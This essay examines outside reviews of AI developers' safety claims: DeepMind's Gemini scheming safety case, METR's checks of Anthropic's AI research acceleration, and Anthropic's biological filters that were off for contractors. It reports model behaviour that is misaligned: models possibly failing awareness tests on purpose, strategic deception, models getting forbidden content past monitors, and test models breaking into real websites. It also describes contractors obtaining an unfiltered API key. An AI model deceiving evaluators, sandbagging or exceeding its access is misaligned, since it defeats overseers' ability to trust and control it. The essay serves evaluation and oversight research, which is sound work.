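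Two works could not have established a consensus even if both had fully supported the claim. DeepMind would have needed a survey or a broad literature review, and some reason to believe that the experts had judged independently, a condition Dellsén considers essential. Researchers disagree about related questions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who wrote that most papers on scheming "skip basic scientific rigor", and José Orallo, an AI researcher at Cambridge, who said that AI evaluation is "in disarray". Neither was discussing DeepMind's premise, but their comments make it hard to assume that the field has a settled view on scheming.

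### What the tests supported

The reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false. They answered in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show stealth or situational awareness in DeepMind's tests. They found weak support for the claim that it lacked these abilities in real use, and the safety case depends on that second claim.

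One reason is that the tests resemble each other. In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model has to realise that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Suppose that a model with basic awareness would fail any one test half the time. It would fail all of eleven independent tests about once in 2,000 attempts, but all of three independent tests once in eight. Failing every test would therefore be strong evidence that a model lacks basic awareness if there were eleven independent tests, but fairly weak evidence if there were three.

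The stealth tests were more varied, but only two of the five gave DeepMind's claim much support. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other it had to get forbidden content past a monitor. Two others counted slightly against the claim. In one of these, current models swayed people's decisions without being detected between 35% and 56% of the time, although the reviewers thought this measured persuasion more than stealth.

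DeepMind also had no proof that the model was trying its best. A model with good situational awareness might recognise a test of situational awareness and fail it deliberately. The results can therefore rule out a clever, deceptive model only if one already assumes that the model isn't one. The reviewers say DeepMind acknowledged this limitation but did nothing to address it.

They also argued that no amount of outside testing could provide the assurance normally expected of systems that can cause severe harm. Engineers of such systems often aim for a failure probability of around one in a billion. Even if every test were independent and realistic, showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion tests without a failure. This is a fair argument against relying on tests alone, but it applies equally to every AI developer.

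### Whether Google relied on the safety case

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a decision to deploy a model, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision. If it was research, it would be unfair to fault DeepMind for not publishing a full engineering file with it, though the problems with the cited works and the narrow tests would remain.

The published safety case seems to have played little part in the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it didn't come out until May 2025. Google had released the model in late March without a safety report, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). Three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page summary, and British lawmakers complained that it contained no substantive detail about outside testing, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind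 of breach of trust* (2025). DeepMind's staff may have had some of the safety case's results before it was published, and a fuller model card cited it in June.

Google later used the same argument to assess Gemini 3 Pro, so a weakness in the first premise matters beyond Gemini 2.5 Pro. In November 2025 outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. But in the report that gave this conclusion, Google also called its approach to misalignment exploratory and said that it had set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

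Later models have also made the second premise harder to defend. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model, in its "Deep Think" mode, passed three awareness tests almost every time, though no earlier model had solved them consistently. It did worse on other tests and stayed below the company's alert threshold. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google's next major model recognises when it is being tested much more often than its predecessors did. If future models clearly have basic situational awareness, the argument will depend entirely on their lack of stealth.

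In April 2026 Google made stealth and situational awareness a formal capability level in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Models that reach this level will get periodic assessments of the remaining risk. The framework requires a safety case only when a model reaches one of the higher, "critical" levels, and Google treats a model below all the levels as acceptable. Google can therefore clear a model on its test results without restating why severe harm would require these two abilities. The choice of level still depends on that assumption, but outsiders have less written argument to examine.

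Google published the framework ten days before the review's date, so the framework was not a response to the published review, although DeepMind may have seen a draft. DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly.

### What four person-months bought

In roughly four person-months, Barrett and colleagues found ten defeaters that DeepMind had not listed. They showed that a claim of expert consensus rested on two works that did not support it, and that eleven tests amounted to about three. They also listed the information that a developer should give future reviewers. At $25,000 per person-month, the work cost about $100,000. The regulator in the earlier worked example would have paid up to $16 million for a test that caught only 40% of unsafe models.

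But the review was not a test of that kind. The reviewers say that their counter-cases do not try to show that severe harm will occur, and that the gaps they found are typical of the field. Feakins and colleagues had already found that a different AI safety case had one of the same faults, evidence attached to a claim without an argument connecting the two. If reviewers would find serious gaps in nearly every current safety case, whether or not the system was safe, the review's detection rate and false-alarm rate would both be close to 100%, and it would not help anyone decide whether to release the system. It could still be very useful to a developer willing to fix the argument, or to a regulator deciding how much weight to give the argument.

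Several questions could not be settled from public documents:

- which Google teams used the model, with what tools and permissions
- how closely people supervised it, and how often they missed a bad change
- whether DeepMind had a fuller analysis of the risks that it did not publish
- whether anyone used the safety case to approve a release

DeepMind could have answered most of these questions in an afternoon. Because it did not, the reviewers spent part of their time writing their own description of the system and analysis of the risks. This helped them understand the problem and kept DeepMind's assumptions from shaping their thinking. Even reviewers with full access would find it difficult to determine whether the model had deliberately failed the tests.

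The review could also have been much shorter. After the first reading, the reviewers, especially the more experienced ones, had already noted many of the problems they later analysed in detail, and all of them could see that the case was incomplete. With closer contact, the reviewers say, they could have rejected it then and asked DeepMind for the missing descriptions and risk analysis. If they had stopped after two weeks, they would have spent about 12 working days between them instead of 78. They might then have missed the problem with the cited works, so a short review should include looking up the sources for the most important premises. The formal weighing of the evidence would be easier to drop, since the two people who did it found the exercise instructive but the results not directly useful.

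A longer review did not catch everything either. When the team reread its first notes at the end, it found several significant points that nobody had developed. One was that DeepMind had examined whether the model could scheme but not whether it tended to. Others have since studied models' tendency to scheme. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5, partly because the models play along when they recognise a scenario as fictional.

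A three-month review can last as long as the interval between releases. Google published its report on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and released Gemini 3.1 Pro three months later. A review that began the day Gemini 3 Pro was released would have finished at about the time Gemini 3.1 Pro came out. Google introduced its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, which would have left more time for a review. The review of Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared when the model was more than a year old.

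Most of that delay was avoidable. Six people working full time could do the same 78 person-days of work in less than three weeks. That work covered only one round of criticism, however, and the developer would need more time to respond. Reviewers can also reuse much of their work when a developer applies the same argument to a new model. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro largely the same tests as Gemini 2.5 Pro and interpreted the results using the same two premises, so a second review could have started with what had changed.

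## METR's checks of Anthropic's claims about automated AI research

A review takes weeks or months, so it becomes less useful as new models arrive faster, and AI may speed up their arrival. If an AI system does much of the research behind its successor, the successor comes sooner and can do even more of the research behind the next model. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. One danger is that nobody will have time to check each model before it helps build the next one.

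METR checked Anthropic's claims about automated AI research twice in 2026. In May it found the company's argument inadequate but accepted the conclusion. In November METR had far better evidence, but Anthropic did not let it publish most of what it found most informative.

### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and all its weaker models. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 was not close to replacing AI researchers, and it treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields. Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work for them to show the limits of its abilities, so the company relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees that METR criticised in March.

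METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines that survey in more detail. The survey's crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 45% and at 1% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

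The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. The title named the stricter safety level that Anthropic would have to apply to a more capable model, and the opening line told employees that the survey was one of the main inputs to the decision about whether to apply it. The crucial question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought all of this could make employees understate what the model could do. It also doubted that they could judge this accurately, because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers about AI's effect on people's work.

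After following up with the five who first answered otherwise, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 people surveyed believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR learned in correspondence that one of those five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and said this person "was clearly answering something different". The accurate result was 15 answers of "below 50%" and one unknown. The unknown answer came from one of the few people who had initially been worried, so it was more likely than the others to have been a yes. Fifteen negative answers would also be a small sample. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 15 would include none of them about a fifth of the time.

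METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it. For example, AI systems might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic also gave no argument that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity. METR thought automation would probably happen in that order but lacked the expertise in those fields to investigate it.

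METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April, about seven weeks after starting the review. The second version left out two complaints, including the one about the missing answer, because METR expected Anthropic to correct its report. As with the sabotage review, METR recommends the original version.

### What later evidence can replace

If METR had relied only on the original report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and because the public had used the model for months without anyone credibly reporting that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science.

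This was a reasonable way to settle a question about Opus 4.6. The survey had asked employees to predict the next three months, which had largely passed by the time METR published its review. Suppose a regulator had put the chance that the model could do a researcher's whole job at 5%. If it could, there was perhaps an 80% chance that some user would have noticed and told others by then. Hearing nothing would lower the regulator's estimate to about 1%. A few months of waiting can therefore replace a badly designed survey when the ability is one that many users would notice.

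Waiting for public evidence reveals much less about what happens inside a company. If Anthropic's staff used a model to speed up their own research, the public might have only a 10% chance of hearing about it, so hearing nothing would lower the estimated probability that this had happened only from 5% to about 4.5%. METR said Anthropic's argument had missed the possibility of such an internal speedup, and investigating it would require the company's internal data.

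As in the sabotage review, the later evidence existed only because Anthropic had already released the model. By the time METR finished, Anthropic had built the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, and METR noted that its review did not apply to that model. A company that used the same survey for its next model would again have weak evidence.

### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

Anthropic's next full risk report came out in August 2026 and covered events up to 15 July. By then the company was tracking the pace of its research as well as whether AI could replace its researchers. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's explanation that it was most concerned about a feedback loop that would produce the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in scale within a year.

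The company set its threshold far below that. It would reach the threshold when AI had doubled the pace of progress from what it was before AI began to accelerate it. A doubling caused by hiring more people would not count. Anthropic described the threshold as a potential early warning and said that crossing it would not show that the danger had already arrived.

By the time its models reach the threshold, Anthropic plans to have:

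- completed ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- kept records of all critical AI development and used AI to search them for threats and suspicious behaviour
- assessed its models' behaviour systematically, including by studying their internal workings
- made its own attempts to get past its safeguards more effective than those of the outsiders it rewards for finding weaknesses

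The company therefore had a practical reason to care whether progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 or 2.1. In thezvi's judgement, the company was not close to having all four measures in place.

The August report also gave evidence that AI could not yet replace Anthropic's research staff. In one test, models had to find the root cause of problems the company had already solved. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 54.8% of them, and an unreleased model called Model 2 succeeded on 62.8%. Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company still considered the most serious risks low, but higher than in its previous report.

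Anthropic's public report said that research progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. METR read both the public and private versions of the report, along with other unpublished data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, published by KSL. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates.

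A factor of 1.97 is less than 2, so Anthropic's statement was true, and an evaluator who checked only whether each sentence was correct would have passed it. But the statement would also have been true if progress had accelerated by only 5%, so readers could not tell whether the company was very close to its threshold or far from it. Anthropic could have told them much more by publishing the estimate with its margin of error, without explaining how it had achieved the speed-up.

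### What METR found in Anthropic's data

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic improvements, staff surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

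METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The documentation for the public model Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names three of them, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Models 3 and 4 were also too recent for the August report, so part of the difference between Anthropic's account and METR's could reflect progress made in the meantime.

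From everything it had seen, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the statistical interval because METR was also unsure how well the index measures real progress.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, however, it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, though it was very uncertain about this figure. The timing fits, since progress accelerated around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, according to 80,000 Hours.

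Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, where users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had given them little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company as much. Suppose a researcher spends half of each project writing code and half waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast and leaves the waiting unchanged, the project finishes only about 1.8 times as fast. Very high personal estimates and a doubling of the company's speed can therefore both be correct.

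80,000 Hours considers the philosopher Toby Ord's objection to the public estimate the best one. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a run of that size usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Ord thinks that, after allowing for this jump, the scores show that progress sped up by a factor of only 1.4. METR had tried different statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out particular models, and almost every version gave a factor of about two. That consistency is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it does not settle whether a one-off jump should count as a faster trend.

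The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, and that they had received so much attention because Anthropic had redacted the other evidence. If so, Ord has shown that the public evidence is weak but not that METR is wrong. Nobody outside the two organisations can tell how strongly the private evidence supports METR's conclusion.

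METR's index may also overstate or understate progress. It mainly covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and progress on less tidy work may have been slower. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later increase. But the index has sometimes understated growth in models' practical effects, and some of the underlying growth rates had recently risen further. METR also looked for obstacles that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power, and found no significant ones. It was not confident in that finding, because its view of these obstacles had changed several times as it received more information.

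### What outside experts had expected

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. METR's team had not expected much acceleration either. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's assessment on uncutnews.ch, this was because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress in AI depends on ever more computing power. A marked acceleration would therefore probably require a remarkable increase in something else.

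Other forecasts had come closer than Greenblatt's. The scenario *AI 2027* had placed a similar speed-up in early 2027, only a few months later than METR found it. thezvi was not surprised by METR's result and points out that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier. That figure was closer to METR's estimate than Greenblatt's forecast was. The comparison is a little unfair to Greenblatt, whose forecast was older, but it shows that an independent expert is not always a better source than the developer.

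If METR is right, deferring to the more cautious experts would therefore have misled people. Greenblatt's highest figure, 1.3, was about the lowest that would not have surprised METR after its investigation. A board that accepted his forecast would have thought the threshold was far off and seen no need to hurry to finish the four safeguards. It would also have seen little reason to pay for METR's investigation, which would have seemed unlikely to find anything important.

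The cautious experts may have reasoned well from the evidence they had. Someone who knew only about the public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models make that much harder to argue. Huemer's argument gave METR no reason to defer to forecasters who had never seen Anthropic's data. Because the experts disagreed, it also did not imply that the public should adopt Greenblatt's forecast.

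Ord's figure also makes it harder to judge the forecasts. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone has sped it up by a factor of about 1.32, and Greenblatt's upper estimate was almost exactly right. According to 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt nonetheless says he was seriously wrong, and he now thinks superintelligence within one or two years is considerably more likely than he did before. He changed his mind because of a report from which Anthropic had removed much of the important evidence.

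### Relying on METR's judgement

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. According to thezvi, the material Anthropic removed included the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

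METR acknowledges in its text on uncutnews.ch that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal, given the stakes. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. With one clear measurement, readers would only have to trust METR to report it honestly. Here they also have to trust METR to interpret the evidence well, even though its own team disagreed about it.

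METR also had to trust people at Anthropic. The two employees who worked with it most closely spent substantial time collecting data, doing analysis and commenting on METR's work. METR believed that they knew more about measuring this kind of acceleration than anyone else at the company, so their help was valuable. But members of the public who accept METR's estimate are also indirectly trusting Anthropic's records and some of its analysis.

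Other experts, in turn, learn from METR's public report. Shlegeris now puts the chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year at about one in three. If Shlegeris, Greenblatt and a dozen others now agree that Anthropic's research has accelerated, they share METR as a source. Their opinions were less accurate before the report, but more independent.

More usefully, the economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to examine one reason for doubt, that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with those of its rivals. According to 80,000 Hours, he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but came away convinced. His check was only partial because he could not see the private evidence, but he could have reached a different answer from METR's.

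There are other reasons to take METR's estimate seriously. METR had not expected to find much acceleration, so its finding is unlikely to reflect only what it was looking for. It had also seen material that outside critics had not, as in its 2025 sabotage review, when it read an unredacted draft. But these reasons don't let a reader verify the 80% figure for AI's share of the speed-up, which matters a great deal to the threshold.

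Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that concerned METR.

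This argument is serious because details of how to speed up AI research could help other developers build dangerous systems sooner, whereas a description of a failed safety test can usually help them avoid the same failure. But Anthropic would also have a commercial reason to withhold the details about speeding up research, and readers cannot tell which passages it would have removed for safety alone. METR's assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

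Another reader could examine the full report without making it public. thezvi suggests that the US Congress should obtain it by subpoena. A second group of evaluators could read the same evidence and record their own estimate before seeing METR's. If the two estimates matched, the public would have much more reason to trust them, and Anthropic's competitors would learn almost nothing. The second estimate would be free of METR's errors of interpretation, though any errors in Anthropic's data would affect both.

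### Whether Anthropic had reached its threshold

An acceleration of about two does not settle whether Anthropic had reached its threshold, because the threshold counts only the part attributable to AI. If progress was 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution was

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

On these figures, total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast for AI alone to account for a doubling. But METR's baseline is a period that ended in October 2025, and AI may already have been speeding up research by then. If AI had made research 20% faster during that period, its total contribution would be slightly more than a doubling. Small changes in assumptions that outsiders cannot check can therefore determine whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

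thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who compared her colleagues' report with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. METR's figures make this plausible but far from certain. If we treat the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability distribution, there is about a one in five chance that progress was more than 2.25 times as fast.

One in five is a high probability for an early warning. Suppose Anthropic considers finishing its safeguards too late ten times as bad as finishing them too early. By the reasoning behind the regulator's release threshold, it should then act once the chance that it has crossed the line exceeds one in 11, or about 9%. A company that waits until its best estimate reaches 2 is treating the two mistakes as about equally bad, which defeats the purpose of an early warning.

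On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. 80,000 Hours reported that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, while UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying TechCrunch, reported that the company might soon cross it and had not identified any current model as past it. Anthropic's policy covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one that it has observed, which helps reconcile the two accounts.

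Anthropic's admission is stronger evidence than its August reassurance. A developer that says it has met a threshold takes on extra obligations, so it has less reason to overstate its progress than to understate it. It still has some reason to overstate it, since investors may like to hear that a company's research is accelerating. METR may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic was already planning to publish its own analysis of where it stood, so it might have reached the same conclusion without METR.

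In the filing, Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration promptly and might fail to do so again. It said it did not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight, and was considering changes to its safety policy to keep people in control. 80,000 Hours noted that Anthropic did not say what it would do about having met the threshold, only that it was evaluating the implications.

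## Anthropic's missing biological safeguards and SecureBio's review

METR and Anthropic had to interpret complicated evidence to estimate how fast Anthropic's research was moving. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much simpler problem. It said that the filters, known as classifiers, that block requests for help with biological weapons had been off for some users for eleven months.

### What went wrong

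Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025. The Next Web reports that from then until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and the vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations. The platforms generated about 133 million exchanges.

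The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the filters and the logging that would have flagged suspicious conversations for review, so Anthropic could look for past misuse only by going back to the raw transcripts.

Outside firms had vetted the contractors. Anthropic acknowledged that many of these firms could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers, and that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them. Yet in May 2025 Anthropic had said that it manually vetted users exempt from the filters, looking at their organisations and information security, which was untrue of the contractors.

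The Next Web does not report how Anthropic discovered the gap. An outside tip in April 2026 revealed a separate failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

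### The search for misuse

To find out whether anyone had exploited the missing filters, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors tried to make the models misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random sample of 30 from the contractor exercises. They found a handful of conversations that could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose, but no clearly concerning misuse.

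This is good evidence that misuse was rare, but Anthropic looked least carefully where an attacker could most easily have gone unnoticed. By its own account, an attacker whose job was testing the models for misbehaviour would have had the access they needed, and their questions would have looked like ordinary work. If five of the 378 transcripts had come from real attackers, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three. Reading the other 348 at ten minutes each would have taken one person 58 hours, which seems a reasonable amount of time to spend settling the question. Even then, Anthropic would have needed to know how often Sonnet 5 overlooked dangerous conversations, which it could have measured by planting some examples.

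Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The models' limited abilities may also have kept the risk low. The company has said that older models such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. This finding is less reassuring about unskilled users, who have more to learn from a model, and about the more capable models Anthropic built towards the end of the period.

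In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. It now says the risk at that time was low, even though the search found no misuse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the disclosure, calls this a quiet retroactive downgrade. The change was right because a rating should reflect what could have happened as well as what did.

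The company also said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi mentions a similar issue that Anthropic had already found. During tests, some of its models had unintended internet access and broke into real websites, and Anthropic did not notice until it reviewed its records.

### Checking the argument and checking the fact

The gap in Anthropic's safeguards was the same kind of error as the filter left off at night in the hospital example, but on a much larger scale. The claim that filters and vetting together keep dangerous help away from attackers is reasonable, but examining that claim, however carefully, would not have revealed a wrong setting on one platform.

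Access to confidential documents would not necessarily have helped either. Reuters reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, published a pilot review of the February report, but it does not give the review's date or findings. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later Anthropic model, cites SecureBio's report when it recommends that an assessor should get all the non-public data behind a company's judgement and answers to follow-up questions.

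Access to the data behind the February judgement would be generous, but that data might not have included the feedback platforms. Anthropic has since admitted that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The gap was open when the company published the February report, and the company had not noticed it. SecureBio could have read everything Anthropic relied on, agreed with every inference and still known nothing about the 50,000 contractors. Whether SecureBio could have found the gap by testing the platforms depends partly on whether it did its review before April, when the gap closed.

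| Check | Would it have revealed the gap? |
|---|---|
| Reading the published risk report | No |
| Reading the confidential data behind the report | Probably not, since Anthropic had not considered the platforms |
| Testing the filters on the public product | No, since the gap affected only the feedback platforms |
| Asking for a list of every way to reach the models, with filter records for each | Probably |
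| Sending a test message from a contractor's account | Yes |

A test message can be harmless. Antivirus programs recognise a harmless standard file, so anyone can check that a scanner works without handling a real virus. A developer could similarly program its biological filters to block a particular meaningless phrase. With such a phrase, an evaluator with a contractor's account could have found the gap in minutes.

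Such a test is almost always right about whether a filter is on, so it can be worth doing even when everyone is confident that it is. Suppose a regulator thinks there is only a 1% chance that a filter is off, and expects a year without it to cause $10 million of harm on average. If the developer would repair the filter at once, the test is worth up to $100,000 and should cost far less. The test doesn't measure how well the filter recognises real requests for dangerous help, which requires a harder test and people who understand biology.

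The test also has to be repeated, because someone can change a setting the day after an evaluator leaves. If traffic was steady, the contractors generated about 12 million exchanges a month. A monthly test would have limited the unprotected exchanges to roughly that number, and an automatic daily test to about 400,000.

SecureBio's published rules already come close to requiring this kind of check. SecureBio says it tests models in a form as close as possible to the planned release, including the safeguards. It also asks for a version without safeguards, to learn what the model could do if someone got past them. But developers normally set up special access for evaluators, and a filter that works there may be missing elsewhere. To test what contractors could do, SecureBio would have needed to log in as a contractor.

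### Choosing which facts to test

An evaluator can test only some of the hundreds of factual statements in a long risk report. Karnofsky's method of checking a few claims thoroughly works well for claims that appear in the report. It would have failed here, because even tracing every sentence of the February report to its source would not have revealed a platform that the report left out. Evaluators therefore also need to make their own list of who can use a model and how they reach it, perhaps starting from payroll, billing and computing records, which a company keeps for other reasons.

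They should then send at least one test message on each route, which would have found the gap for certain. Randomly sampling all the company's traffic would have been much less likely to find it. If the contractors had produced one in every 1,000 exchanges, a random sample of 100 would have had only about a 10% chance of including any of theirs.

thezvi makes a similar point about a different system, the automatic monitoring of how Anthropic's own staff use its models. In August 2026 that monitoring covered 25% of some kinds of use and 0.2% of others, and left out some non-coding work altogether. thezvi argues that a company should never create a completely safe zone, even where it cannot think of anything that might go wrong. The feedback platforms support this argument. One exchange in every million would have given Anthropic 133 to look at, and none of them would have had a filter record.

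After covering every route once, an evaluator should spend the remaining time on facts that matter to the conclusion and could be false for a long time without anyone noticing. Customers complain within minutes if a model stops answering, but not if a filter stops blocking, and here the fault had also disabled the records that might have revealed it. Exemptions deserve particular attention because each one deliberately turns off a safeguard in some cases, and it can easily apply more widely than its designers intended without anyone noticing.

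The contractors might also have reported the missing filters. Some of them spent their working days trying to get harmful answers from the models, and probably saw answers that the filters should have blocked. But they had no reason to report this if they did not know that the filters were supposed to be running. A developer could show contractors a short description of the safeguards on their platform, much as Anthropic let employees read its checklist answers to METR. The developer could then pay for reports of anything that did not match the description.

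AI may also make factual checks easier. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked whether a draft of the August report misrepresented or omitted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web, and found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Because Anthropic used its own model to review an assessment of its own models, an outside evaluator should not treat a finding of no problems as independent evidence. A specific discrepancy is more useful because a person can check it against the records.

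### When the evidence is dangerous

Outsiders are more limited in checking claims about biological risk than in checking whether a filter is missing. To judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon, an evaluator has to see the questions, the model's answers and the experts' reasons for calling an answer useful or useless. Publishing all of this could help an attacker. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as one reason for showing evaluators confidential material and letting them publish their conclusions. A company might release the commercial details it removed from METR's assessment once they are out of date, but a working method for making a weapon could stay dangerous for decades.

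Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that outsiders could clearly interpret only the results of benchmarks, which are sets of questions with fixed answers that a computer can mark. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The companies had not published enough about the rest for readers to tell what a score meant.

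SecureBio tries to be accountable for what it keeps secret. It withholds material that appears on a list of requests models should refuse, or that it judges dangerous after consulting academics, civil society groups or governments. It then states whether the omissions affect its conclusions. Developers may not use redactions to hide unfavourable results. SecureBio also keeps some test questions from developers and reports only overall scores, so that companies cannot tune a model to the test. As a result, even a developer cannot fully check SecureBio's marking.

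Outsiders can still examine how a company designed its tests without seeing dangerous information. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* did this using only public evidence. It agreed with Anthropic that the model probably could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon, but found that Anthropic's judgement might rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed chemical weapons. If one in four qualified chemists would have been alarmed by what the model could do, there is a 42% chance that three chosen at random would include none of them. The review also estimated that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's ability.

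Almost everyone has to defer, though, on whether the experts judged the answers correctly. The few people who can check often work on the same projects. SecureBio helped develop several of the tests in Anthropic's own assessment of Mythos Preview, according to *SecureBio*, an online profile of the group. Epoch AI lists SecureBio's virology test among the three most common in the companies' published evaluations. SecureBio has also won contracts to develop biological evaluations for the US government and the European Commission (SecureBio, 2026).

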